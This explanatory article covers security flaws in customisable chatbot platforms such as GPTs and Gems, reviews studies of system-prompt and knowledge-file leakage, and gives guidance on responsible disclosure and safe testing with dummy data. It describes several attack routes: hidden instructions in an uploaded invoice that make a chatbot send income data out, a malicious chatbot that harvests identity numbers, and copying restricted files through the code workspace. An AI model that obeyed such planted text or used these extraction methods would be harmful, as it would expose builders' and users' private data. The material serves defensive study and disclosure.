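# Responsible disclosure of security flaws in customisable AI chatbot platforms

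## Customisable chatbots and the disclosure of their flaws

A customisable chatbot platform is an online service that lets people without programming skills set up and share a chatbot. The creator writes instructions in ordinary language, uploads some files and may also link another online service. The platform then feeds all of this to an existing AI model. The best-known custom chatbots are the GPTs that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has hosted since November 2023. Google's Gems work in much the same way.

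Custom chatbots have their own security flaws. Strangers have got them to reveal the instructions and files their builders gave them, and some flaws have exposed what users typed. Responsible disclosure means telling whoever can fix a flaw before telling the public. This is harder with custom chatbots than with ordinary software, largely because four parties have a stake in each one: the operator that runs the platform, the builder who configures the chatbot, the user who talks to it, and any outside service it connects to. It is often unclear which of them can fix the flaw.

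### What goes into a custom chatbot

Suppose an accountant builds a chatbot that gives tax advice to freelancers. She first writes the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model reads before each conversation. These tell the chatbot to ask where the user pays tax, to discuss only income tax, and to suggest a paid consultation to anyone with foreign earnings. She then uploads knowledge files for the chatbot to use: her firm's guide to deductible expenses and, carelessly, a spreadsheet of the fees that named clients pay. A GPT can hold up to 20 such files of up to 512 MB each, according to OpenAI's help page *Creating and editing GPTs*.

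She can also switch on tools. Code execution lets the model write and run small programs, so the chatbot can add up a column of expenses instead of guessing the total. Web search lets it look up this year's thresholds. A GPT can reach other services through either actions or apps, but not both at once. An action calls an outside service the builder has chosen and defined, such as the accountant's appointment system. An app works through an account the user has connected, such as his cloud storage.

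The user's contribution is usually the more sensitive one. A freelancer types in his income and a question about work he never declared, uploads bank statements, and perhaps connects his storage account. He can also bring a GPT into an existing chat by typing an @ sign. The conversation then keeps its context, as OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains, including whatever he discussed earlier. However, GPTs do not draw on saved memory or previous conversations, and builders cannot view the individual conversations users have with their GPTs.

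That last assurance does not cover data sent to outside services. When a GPT uses an app or an action, it may send relevant parts of the user's input to an outside service, and OpenAI neither audits nor controls what the service does with them. The builder may own that service. If the accountant runs the appointment system herself, she receives whatever the chatbot sends there, although ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the transfer first.

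### Why a model confuses instructions with data

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Before the tax chatbot answers, the platform assembles that sequence from the operator's rules, the accountant's system prompt, passages from her knowledge files, the results of any search or calculation, and the conversation so far. Markers show where each part begins and who supplied it. But the markers are tokens too, and whether the model treats a part as an instruction or as quoted text depends only on the weight it learned in training to give that part.

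A well-written database program avoids this problem by sending the command and the customer's name separately. If a customer types a command into the name field, the program stores it as a name and does not run it. A language model has no such separation, so a line in an uploaded invoice that reads like an instruction reaches the model in the same form as the accountant's own instructions.

Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its builder or user. Operators train their models to resist it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes research on an "instruction hierarchy", which is meant to help models tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. OpenAI also uses automated monitors that block attacks, sealed-off environments for running code, and requests for confirmation before sensitive steps.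 No single layer of defence is reliable, and OpenAI called resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem". Its wording was about as cautious the following spring, when *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), which launched a successor to GPTs, said only that safeguards "help" when an agent encounters misleading content.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types the attack. For example, a user might ask the tax chatbot, under some pretext, for its hidden instructions or the spreadsheet of fees. The victims are the accountant and her clients. Extracting a system prompt this way is called prompt leakage, and researchers who have tried it on large numbers of public GPTs report high success rates.

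Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through something the victim trusts, such as a web page, a file or an email, and the victim is usually the user. In OpenAI's example, a person asks an AI agent to answer the night's email, and planted text in one message causes the agent to look for bank statements in the mailbox and share them with the attacker. In the tax example, the freelancer might upload an invoice from a client he barely knows, containing instructions in text too faint to see for the model to send his income figures to an outside address. Sending private data to an attacker outside the platform is called exfiltration, and it requires a route out, such as a web request or an action. If the platform blocks every such route, the invoice can still mislead the chatbot into giving bad advice, but the figures stay on the platform.

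An attacker can build a chatbot to steal data from its users. For example, they might publish a free tax chatbot whose system prompt tells the model to persuade users to share their identity numbers and then pass the numbers to an action. Training a model to rank instructions by their source probably does little against this, because the attacker writes the system prompt, a source the model has learned to trust. Vetting shared chatbots and requesting approval before data leaves the platform look more useful.

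The term "prompt injection" has more than one meaning. OpenAI explains it as the work of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, so a user who extracts a system prompt has not injected anything by that definition. Many researchers use the term for both kinds of attack. If a report uses only the term "prompt injection", the recipient has to guess who attacked whom and may mishandle the report.

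### Who can be harmed and who can repair what

| Party | In the tax example | What it stands to lose | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company that runs the platform | Users' trust; legal liability if private data escapes | The model, monitors, code isolation, approval requests; it can also remove a chatbot |
| Builder | The accountant | Her instructions, her firm's files, her clients' confidence | Instructions, files, choice of tools and connections |
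| User | The freelancer | What he typed, uploaded or connected | Nothing in the chatbot; he can disconnect accounts or leave |
| Outside service | The appointment system | Its own records; time spent on forged requests | Which requests it accepts, from whom, and what it stores |

Most flaws belong in more than one row. If a stranger extracts the fee spreadsheet, the accountant can and should delete the file, which takes a minute. But every other builder's files remain just as exposed until the operator changes how the platform handles them. The freelancer is in a worse position because he cannot fix anything when his data leaks, and he may never find out that it has.

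A builder is also less able to fix flaws than the table suggests. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically switches GPTs to a similar current one, and users can often choose a different model. Instructions that resisted extraction on one model may therefore fail on another, even if the accountant has not changed them. If she moves to a subscription that does not include editing, other people can keep using her GPT, but she can no longer correct it.

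When an organisation uses GPTs, the owner of its workspace (its shared ChatGPT account) also has some control over them. The owner can restrict actions to approved web domains, and actions do not work until the owner lists some, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. Owners can also limit staff to outside GPTs that the owners have approved. However, the setting that lets owners turn apps on or off covers only GPTs built inside the workspace. If a builder leaves the organisation, ownership of the GPT passes to a workspace owner, so there is still someone to receive a report about it.

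With so many parties involved, the person who finds a flaw ends up coordinating its disclosure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight of them coordinate with other organisations in some form, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder must notify each affected party separately. The paper is mainly about flaws shared by several companies' models, but someone who finds a flaw in a single custom chatbot faces the same task.

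### The vocabulary of disclosure

Longpre and colleagues define a *flaw* as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone or something violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw requires neither intent to harm nor actual harm. An *incident* is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. They define *vulnerability* and *hazard* identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that security professionals use the first term and safety engineers the second. Security programmes tend to define a vulnerability more narrowly, as a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a system's security. The extractable fee spreadsheet is a flaw from the day the accountant uploads it, and an incident occurs when somebody takes it. If the chatbot invents a tax deduction, that is also a flaw, but a security team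 may well decline the report because no attacker is involved.

Someone who finds a flaw can disclose it in several ways. *Private reporting* means telling only those who can fix it, with no commitment to publish. *Full disclosure* means publishing every technical detail at once, whether or not a fix exists. Its defenders argue that people at risk deserve to know immediately and that companies act faster under public pressure. The objection is that attackers can read the details too. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports the flaw privately and agrees with the recipient on when to publish, often with a deadline in case the fix is delayed.

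Coordinated disclosure grew out of a dispute over how to report software security flaws. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT, to collect reports of flaws and pass them privately to software makers. Many makers failed to act on the reports, and from 1993 frustrated researchers published full details on a mailing list called Bugtraq. The eventual compromise was private notice with a time limit, first called "responsible disclosure". Microsoft switched to "coordinated" in 2010, partly because the older name implied that everyone who published early was irresponsible.

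The case for full disclosure is weaker for hosted chatbots than it was for the programs discussed on Bugtraq. An administrator who read about a hole in installed software could switch off the affected part, but a chatbot's user can do little except stop using it. Builders can do more, because a warning lets them take down sensitive files before the operator fixes the flaw. In practice, much full disclosure in AI may happen by default. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and they link this to the many jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety rules) that people post on social media instead.

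A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI offers rewards for prompt injections when the researcher shows a realistic way to expose users' data. The booby-trapped invoice fits that description much better than the leaked system prompt does. A *CVE* is an entry with a unique number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which the American non-profit MITRE started in 1999. People can use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, which matters most when thousands of customers must each install a fix. The operator of a hosted chatbot can fix it once for all users, so it has less reason to request a number.

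### The platforms in December 2026

On 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs and move builders to plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give the dates for affected Enterprise workspaces, which are accounts for large organisations. Migration was to open on 22 September, the creation of new GPTs ended on 26 October, and the standard retirement date is 11 December.

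The timetable is less clear for other plans. Personal accounts, including paid ones, can no longer create or publish GPTs, though existing ones still run and eligible subscribers can edit theirs. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* extends the transition to every plan but gives detailed dates only for Enterprise, and education workspaces follow their own notices. Comms With AI's guide *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, which its author last checked on 4 December, says custom GPTs stop running on 11 December. It does not limit that date to Enterprise, and it advises readers to go by the notice on their own account. It also says that the exceptions, for approved deferrals and for workspaces under the US government's FedRAMP security programme, end on 28 February 2027, whereas OpenAI's earlier help pages said 11 February.

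A public GPT built in an affected Enterprise workspace retires on that workspace's schedule, even for people who use it from a personal account. OpenAI does not guarantee those people access to the replacement plugin, so they may miss a warning posted there. Once a builder migrates a GPT, the original becomes read-only but stays usable until retirement, so the builder cannot edit it to fix a flaw reported in that interval.

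Google is making a similar move, from Gems to what it calls skills. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire* that Gems on personal accounts became read-only on 17 November and will disappear on 17 December; business customers keep them until at least March 2027 and education customers until June. Comms With AI found no comparable retirement on Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude. Other platforms for building custom chatbots include Quora's Poe and Microsoft's Copilot Studio in the United States, and ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi in China.

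With the replacements, one person still writes instructions and attaches files, and another still brings private data to them, so research on GPTs should apply to that extent. Some of the changes increase exposure. Each Gem had its own conversation, but users can combine several Google skills in one chat, so different authors' instructions can now appear in the same conversation. Files that a skill draws from Google Drive update in real time, so a document can change after the recipient has reviewed and installed the skill.

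OpenAI introduced workspace agents in April 2026 as "an evolution of GPTs" for organisations. It said it would soon make GPTs easy to convert into these agents, but some months later it decided to convert them into plugins instead. The agents run in the cloud on a schedule, keep memories, write code and act through connected tools. A planted instruction that would have affected one conversation with a GPT could persist in an agent's memory or take effect while nobody is watching. Builders can require an agent to ask permission before it sends an email or edits a spreadsheet, and administrators can suspend it.

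## What a custom chatbot can leak and how often it does

A stranger may be able to extract the accountant's system prompt, her knowledge files and the definition of her appointment-system action just by talking to her tax chatbot. A competitor can use the system prompt to build a copy of the chatbot. The fee spreadsheet exposes clients who never chose to be involved with a chatbot. An attacker can learn from the action's definition which outside service the chatbot calls and what data that service accepts. Some builders also paste an API key into the system prompt. An API key is a password that lets a program use a service, often at the key owner's expense.

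Since late 2023, several research groups have tried to extract such material from chatbots that other people had published, and every group succeeded with most of the chatbots it tried. Their success rates are hard to compare because the groups put in different amounts of effort and counted slightly different things as a leak.

### How often system prompts leak

The earliest sizeable test dates from November 2023, the month GPTs launched. Yu, Shu and colleagues at Northwestern University tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by others (*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, 2023). They made up to three attempts on each, since the same request can produce different replies, and counted a success if any attempt got the information they wanted. They extracted 210 of 216 system prompts, or 97.2%. All six failures were among the 96 chatbots that had code execution switched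 off. The team also tried to obtain knowledge files from 24 chatbots and succeeded with all of them.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI has since replaced the models behind GPTs several times. Part of the method also relied on an OpenAI interface that returned file names and sizes to anyone who queried it directly, and OpenAI blocked those queries after the researchers reported the flaw.

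Later tests of OpenAI's store used larger samples. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, drew 10,000 GPTs from a list of 100,000, including both heavily used and barely used ones. They first asked plainly for the instructions, which worked on 9,515 chatbots. Requests that disguised their purpose, some refined by hand, worked on another 378. The total is 9,893, which the paper reports as 98.8%. They held longer conversations with the remaining 107 about what each chatbot did and how. In 54 cases, they used the answers to reconstruct instructions that behaved much like the originals.

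Wei and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained a sentence that OpenAI puts at the start of every GPT's instructions. That test is loose on its own, because Yu and colleagues had seen replies that broke off after this opening and revealed nothing the builder had written. Wei and colleagues therefore took 500 of the easy cases at random and extracted the instructions three times with different requests. In about 80% of these cases, the three versions were more than 90% alike on three measures of similarity, which would be unlikely if the model were making the instructions up.

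*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports a sample of 14,904 GPTs and a leakage rate of 92.2% in its abstract. The rate is based on fewer chatbots, because the researchers tested only 200 in each of two large categories. Their counts by category add up to 4,318 leaking chatbots out of about 4,650, or 92.9%, the figure they give elsewhere in the paper. Rates ranged from 88.5% for image generation to 95.3% for programming, and popular chatbots did little better than obscure ones. The paper's best-known claim, that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection, covers seven kinds of attack, including getting the chatbot to write a phishing email, so it is not a leakage rate.

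The lowest leak rate for OpenAI's store comes from a test of its most popular chatbots. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, sent one basic request to the 96 top-ranked GPTs, and 77 of them (80.2%) disclosed their system prompts. The team then tried a dozen known attack techniques on the 19 that had refused. Three commonly used techniques failed on all 19, while the most effective one worked on 16. Counting these further attempts, at least 93 of the 96 disclosed their prompts, which is close to the rate for the store's other chatbots.

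The best current evidence comes from a broader study led from Zhejiang University, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 200 chatbots on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, Coze, Tongyi, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. They collected hostile requests that security enthusiasts had already published and sent each one ten times.

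They confirmed leaks in one of two ways. Where they could reach the chatbot's builder, they asked whether the text was the real system prompt. Otherwise, the suspected prompt had to appear with consistent meaning in at least seven of the ten replies, and two researchers had to review the logs separately and agree. This rule is stricter than Northwestern's. An attacker needs only one reply that reveals the prompt, but a chatbot that revealed it in six of the ten would count as secure unless its builder confirmed the leak.

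Even so, 1,064 of the 1,200 chatbots (88.7%) leaked. The rates on the six platforms were 81%, 85%, 89%, 90.5%, 93% and 93.5%. The researchers withheld which platform had which rate, so builders cannot use the results to choose between them. They also picked the chatbots to cover a range of popularity and purpose, with equal numbers from large and small platforms, so the overall figure is not an estimate for all custom chatbots.

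| Study | Chatbots tested | What counted as a leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | 216 GPTs | The wanted text in any of three attempts | 97.2% |
| Wei and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 GPTs | OpenAI's standard opening sentence, with up to ten attempts at each stage | 98.8% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues, 2025 | About 4,650 GPTs | A yes-or-no score for the reply to a scripted request | 92.9% |
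| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 96 top-ranked GPTs | The system prompt in reply to one basic request | 80.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 1,200 chatbots on six platforms | The builder's confirmation, or 7 consistent replies out of 10 and two reviewers in agreement | 88.7% |

Much of the spread in the last column probably reflects how hard each team tried. The 2026 team applied a stricter rule to a different set of platforms than the 2023 team, so the fall from 97.2% to 88.7% does not show progress.

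### What the leaked prompts contained

The harm from a leak depends on what the builder wrote. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". On that view, the accountant loses little if a stranger reads her rule about discussing only income tax, but more if the prompt also contains the password to her appointment system.

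Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the 1,064 leaked prompts. The percentages are theirs, and the numbers of chatbots follow from them.

| Content | Share of leaking chatbots | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's task and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and their inputs | 5.1% | About 54 |
| Text from private documents | 4.7% | About 50 |
| The builder's personal details, such as a phone number or home address | 2.9% | About 31 |
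| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | About 17 |
| Confidential defence rules for the underlying model | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

The most serious entry is access secrets, which 17 of the 1,064 chatbots (1.6%) exposed. The category also includes private service addresses and system identifiers, so fewer than 17 may have exposed a working password or key. One popular travel planner did, because its builder had put a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, in the system prompt so that the chatbot could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the key at the builder's expense.

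Seventeen of the 1,200 chatbots tested is a low rate, about 1.4%. Most prompts a finder extracts will contain nothing more sensitive than the builder's own work, but someone who extracts thousands can expect to come across keys. Unlike most of the table's entries, the defence rules in the last row belong to the operator. They turned up mainly on one platform, and an attacker can learn from them what the model will refuse and under which conditions.

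### Knowledge files

A chatbot that appears to disclose its files may be making them up. Earlier researchers had mostly taken a plausible file name as proof of a leak. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) checked chatbots' answers about their files against the real file names, which they found in the messages that OpenAI's servers sent to the user's browser during a conversation. The answers were 84% accurate with code execution on and 65% accurate with it off. Some chatbots listed only part of their files, and others named files that did not exist.

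The same messages turned out to be a leak in themselves. Shen and colleagues describe five routes by which information about knowledge files reached strangers:

- The store's listing data gave the number and type of each chatbot's files to anyone who searched. Of 651,022 GPTs listed in July 2024, 154,870 (about 24%) had files, with an average of four each.
- A hidden message at the start of every conversation gave the files' names and sizes.
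- When the chatbot searched its files for an answer, the server often sent the browser their full text. This exposed 55.3% of the files in the 1,466 chatbots tested. The system took the smallest files first and stopped at roughly 100,000 tokens, so short documents were the most exposed.
- The workspace for code execution let users download the original files.
- The chatbot itself described or quoted its files when asked.

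Only the last of these is prompt injection in the ordinary sense. The first three required no persuasion, because the platform was sending data that the page did not need and relying on the browser not to show it. Builders could do very little about this beyond giving their files meaningless names, because they could not change what OpenAI's servers sent.

The download route was the most damaging. OpenAI placed the builder's files in the code-execution workspace so that the chatbot could open them. Only the builder had permission to download them, and a user who followed a download link got an error. But the restriction did not apply to copies that the chatbot made inside the workspace, so a user could obtain an exact copy of a restricted file. Security engineers call this privilege escalation, gaining a permission that the system was supposed to deny.

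Shen and colleagues tested the flaw on 450 randomly chosen GPTs that had knowledge files. Of the 296 with code execution on, 284 (95.95%) leaked original files. None of the 154 with code execution off did. In six of the other twelve, the attack failed because a technical error stopped all downloads, so the builders' precautions worked in only six cases. The researchers estimated from the store's listing data that about 80,000 chatbots were open to the attack. They reported the flaw to OpenAI, which acknowledged it.

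The accountant can stop this particular download by switching off code execution, but the contents of her spreadsheet may still leak. Yu and colleagues obtained file contents from all ten chatbots they tried without code execution, because a model that can read a file can also repeat it in the conversation. Wu and colleagues got details of all 24 knowledge files they targeted, although these belonged to only five chatbots.

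Two researchers on Shen's team read through 566 downloaded PDFs and labelled 163 (28.8%) as infringing copyright because each carried an explicit notice against copying. They judged 365 to be potentially legitimate and could not classify the other 38. The infringing group included textbooks from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, internal forms from a stock-market company worth about $400 million, and training material for a professional certificate that costs over $2,000. The abstract applies the 28.8% to all leaked files, but it covers only these PDFs. The count may also miss copyrighted files that carry no explicit notice, and it may include books that builders had permission to use.

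These files involve a party with no role on the platform. A publisher whose textbook is in a stranger's chatbot did not build the chatbot, does not use it and probably does not know it exists. Whoever finds the leak may be the only person in a position to tell the publisher.

Leakage varied by platform. Shen and colleagues built test chatbots on Poe and on a smaller service, FlowGPT, and uploaded files to them. On Poe, the chatbot summarised its files when asked, and a window listing its sources displayed their titles and content. The FlowGPT chatbot refused every request, and the researchers found no file data in the messages between the page and the server. They tested only a handful of chatbots, so the result cannot show that FlowGPT is secure, but it suggests that the first three routes came from OpenAI's design and that another operator could avoid them.

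### Why telling the chatbot to keep quiet rarely works

Many builders add a line to the system prompt that forbids the chatbot to reveal it. Yang and colleagues found such instructions in about 52% of the prompts that leaked, and some of these prompts were also labelled confidential.

The 52% is the share of leaking chatbots that had a defensive instruction, not the share of defended chatbots that leaked, because the researchers could examine only the prompts they had extracted. The share of defended chatbots that leaked was at least 80%. About 553 of the leaking chatbots had a defence (52% of 1,064), and 136 chatbots did not leak. If all 136 had a defensive instruction, then 553 of 689 defended chatbots leaked, which gives the 80%. If some of the 136 had no such instruction, the share was higher.

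Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the 2,157 GPTs they counted as having defensive statements, 77.5% revealed their instructions in response to plain requests. Disguised requests and manual refinement raised the total to about 95%. Only 2.5% revealed nothing useful, though that figure involves some guesswork. The 107 chatbots that never revealed their original text make up 5% of the 2,157, so Wei and colleagues seem to have assumed that these chatbots all had defensive statements, without having read their instructions.

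The Northwestern team had looked at the same question on a small scale. Four of the authors, all experienced in attacking language models, tested four chatbots protected by a defensive wording that was popular at the time. The target was the system prompt in two of the chatbots and a file in the other two. Each pair had one chatbot with code execution on and one with it off. Each expert had ten attempts per chatbot.

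With code execution on, all four experts extracted the system prompt, after between two and nine attempts. With it off, three of them failed and the fourth succeeded on the ninth attempt. The files were easier to extract, as every expert obtained the file from both chatbots, and switching off code execution only raised the average number of attempts from about three to about five. According to the paper's summary, the experts bypassed the defence in every case. This is true in that at least one expert succeeded against each chatbot, but three of the sixteen individual efforts failed. Switching off code execution did make the system prompt harder to extract, at least for people limited to ten attempts.

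Some of the file defences failed because they told the chatbot only to refuse requests for the file. In some cases, the chatbot treated the file as part of its instructions and disclosed it to an expert who had asked about them.

A defensive instruction that protects one chatbot may not protect another. Shen and colleagues took three such instructions from chatbots that had resisted their download attack and combined each with three unrelated system prompts. Of the nine resulting chatbots, five leaked all their files, one leaked one of its four files, and three leaked none. The longest instruction, an elaborate set of security rules, failed with all three system prompts. The most effective was a short one that specifically forbade downloading and copying. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer defences generally worked better, especially when they included sample attacks and a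 fixed refusal for the chatbot to use. The two results may not conflict, since the first concerns files and the second instructions, but neither gives builders a reliable formula.

Wu and colleagues are more optimistic. They rebuilt some of the popular GPTs from the prompts they had extracted, added protective wording, and repeated their attacks. They report that the additions worked, but describe them as a low-effort mitigation and not a definitive solution. That caution is sensible because they tested the new wording against the same attacks as before, whereas a real attacker can change approach after a refusal, as the Northwestern experts did.

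Why should a direct order from the builder carry so little weight? Yang and colleagues looked for an answer inside three small open models, whose workings anyone can inspect. When a model chooses its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much influence that token has. It first computes a score *s* for each token, which reflects how closely the token matches what the model is about to write. It then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

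weight of token *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(*s*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*)

Because the score is an exponent, a token that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 7.4 times the attention.

The researchers compared the average attention on the defensive instruction, *D*, with the average attention on the attacker's request, *A*, using the ratio *D* ÷ (*D* + *A*). A ratio of one half means the two had equal influence. The ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded than when it failed, starting from the first token of the reply. Yang and colleagues call this shift "attention drift". They explain that a model is always preparing to answer the latest request, so the words of that request match what it is about to write slightly better than the builder's rule does. Softmax then widens the gap.

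This is a plausible explanation of why a prohibition can fail even when it is in the model's input, but it is less certain that it explains the leaks on commercial platforms. The three models have seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and a link between low attention and successful attacks does not prove that one causes the other.

### Whether newer models do better

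A later study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), tested the underlying models directly. Its contest, named Nevan, covered 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models in one place. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code. An attempt succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply, so invented text could not be mistaken for a leak.

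The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 346 models it could test, or about 86%. Another 17 were unreachable or unsuitable for the test. Most of the successes came quickly, and the agent's first request was enough for 116 models.

The agent failed against 50 models, including many of the newest and strongest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. It succeeded against slightly older models from the same companies, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5. In the last stage of the contest, about 2,700 conversations produced only one more success.

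This is the best reason to think that leakage rates could fall. But newer models are not always safer. GPT-5 did not leak the code, while its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. A GPT could therefore become less secure when it switches automatically to a newer model. Serpa and colleagues also stress that a model that did not leak the code withstood only the techniques they tried.

The contest differs from a real custom chatbot in several ways. The models had no files, tools or web search, each of which gives an attacker more options. They had one short secret and a strict order to protect it, whereas a builder's prompt may run to pages and contain no such order. The secret was also a meaningless code, and Serpa and colleagues leave open whether a model would more carefully guard something it recognised as a credit card number. None of the studies of custom chatbots reports results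 for these newest models, so nobody has yet shown whether their resistance extends to custom chatbots.

### From leakage to loss

These percentages describe what researchers could extract when they tried, not how often anyone else does it. An operator could look for signs of extraction in its conversation records, but outside researchers and builders have no access to those, so the accountant would have no way of noticing if a stranger took her fee spreadsheet.

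Some extraction happens outside research. Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of system prompts that strangers extracted from more than 30 commercial AI products. Most of these products are well-known tools for programmers, though, and attract much more curiosity than a small firm's tax chatbot.

Builders seem to fear copying more than any other loss, and Wei and colleagues showed that it would be easy. They built copies of 50 GPTs from extracted instructions and put the same questions to the copies and the originals. The copies' answers were almost as similar in meaning to the originals' answers (0.81 on average, where 1 is identical) as two answers from the same original were to each other (0.83).

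They also looked for copies already in the store. Among the instructions and actions they had collected, 119 pairs were nearly identical, including two pairs of GPTs with exactly the same instructions from different builders. They could have missed other copies, because their sample contained only one in ten of the GPTs on the list it came from. If a copy and its original were both on that list, the chance of catching both was about 1 in 100. Matching instructions also don't prove theft, because both builders may have started from the same public template.

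There is even less evidence about the more serious losses. Yang and colleagues describe abuse of the travel planner's mapping key only as a possibility, and the builder cancelled the key after their warning. Nobody has measured how often an exposed key leads to a bill, or an exposed client list to a complaint. The samples also include only public chatbots. Organisations keep many others for their own staff, and these may well hold more sensitive files, though fewer people can attack them.

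Finally, the rates cover only what builders put in, and there is no comparable figure for what users type. The nearest is Wei and colleagues' count of data that chatbots collect by design. Of 1,568 GPTs that connected to outside services, 738 passed on users' queries, which can contain anything a user mentions. Eight asked for personal details, such as an email address, that their stated purpose did not require.

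## Testing a platform within the law and without harming others

All the leakage rates above come from chatbots that belonged to someone else. A researcher who only wants to prove that a flaw exists rarely needs to test other people's chatbots. They can build their own as the target, fill it with worthless data and try to steal that data. Operators' rules for outside testers largely require this approach, and it also carries the least legal risk.

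### From reading the rules to deleting the data

A tester starts with the operator's rules, which determine what testing is permitted. A 2024 version of OpenAI's bug bounty rules authorises tests only on in-scope systems and only from the tester's own accounts. Anthropic's rules of May 2026 also require an email address issued by HackerOne, which hosts its programme, and a line in every web request that identifies the tester. These identifiers help the company match a report to its records and may help it distinguish testers from attackers. The tester should save a dated copy of the rules, since Anthropic can change them at any time and applies the old version only to flaws reported before the change. HackerOne advises testers to ask first if a planned test seems borderline.

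Next, the tester builds a chatbot to attack, with the same features as the chatbots thought to be at risk. Because GPTs are being phased out, the tester may have to reuse an old GPT or switch to the plugins that replace them, and a flaw in one may not exist in the other.

If the flaw might expose one person's data to another, the tester needs two accounts of their own, one for each person's role. The *Rules of Engagement* for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, require the same of anyone trying to bypass its access controls. Testing a chatbot's connection to another service requires separate permission from that service. When OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety flaws, it required tests of MCP, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third party involved. A tester can avoid needing a third party's permission by connecting the chatbot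 to a server they run themselves.

A tester should extract as little data as possible. Anthropic forbids exploiting a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove it, and one line from a dummy file is usually enough proof. If someone else's data appears anyway, under OpenAI's rules the tester must stop, report the flaw immediately and delete all copies.

The tester's notes should let someone else check the result without containing anyone's secrets. They should record the time, the accounts and settings used, the requests sent, and the dummy text that came back. Encrypting the notes is sensible even when all the data is fake, because they describe how to exploit an unfixed flaw. If a stranger's data appeared, the tester can describe it, for example as "a fee list with about 40 client names", so that the operator knows what leaked without the data being exposed again in a screenshot.

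Deletion has to cover the chat history, downloads, screenshots and backups, as well as any AI assistant the tester pasted the output into. Anthropic also wants the report to mention any accidental access. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal even to possess, so the usual advice to preserve evidence is dangerous. A tester who comes across such material should not save or forward it, even as proof. Only one of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave any guidance on handling it.

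### A worked example with dummy files

Suppose a researcher suspects that one chatbot can read files uploaded to another, a kind of flaw that GPTs have had. She sets up a victim account and an attacker account that share no workspace, cloud storage or connected app. If they shared any of these, the platform might be passing files between them by design.

On the victim account, the researcher builds a chatbot and uploads a text file containing a random 16-character code. Chatbots often invent the names and contents of files, so the code must be too hard to guess. If each character is a letter or a digit, there are 36¹⁶ possible codes, or about 8 × 10²⁴, and a model has no realistic chance of guessing the right one. She keeps the code out of the file's name, the system prompt and every conversation on the attacker account. She also writes down a second code that she never uploads. If that code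 appears in a reply, the leak is in her own set-up, perhaps because she pasted her notes into the wrong window.

She then builds a second chatbot on the attacker account and tries to get it to read the victim's file. She asks for the file by its exact name because a list of every file within reach might include strangers' files. If the reply contains the first code, the chatbot has read a file from an account it should not be able to reach. She repeats the test with a new file and a new code to rule out a mistake. Then she deletes the victim's file and tries once more. If the code still comes back, builders cannot protect themselves by deleting their files, and the operator needs to know that.

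If a stranger's file name appears despite her care, she leaves the file closed, notes the time and reports the flaw straight away.

The test proves that the barrier between the tester's two accounts failed. It doesn't show how many builders are exposed, but the operator can look for that in its own records, so she doesn't have to open a third person's file to convince it. A negative result proves much less, because the platform may have run her two chatbots on separate machines while other people's chatbots share one.

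### Legal exposure in the United States

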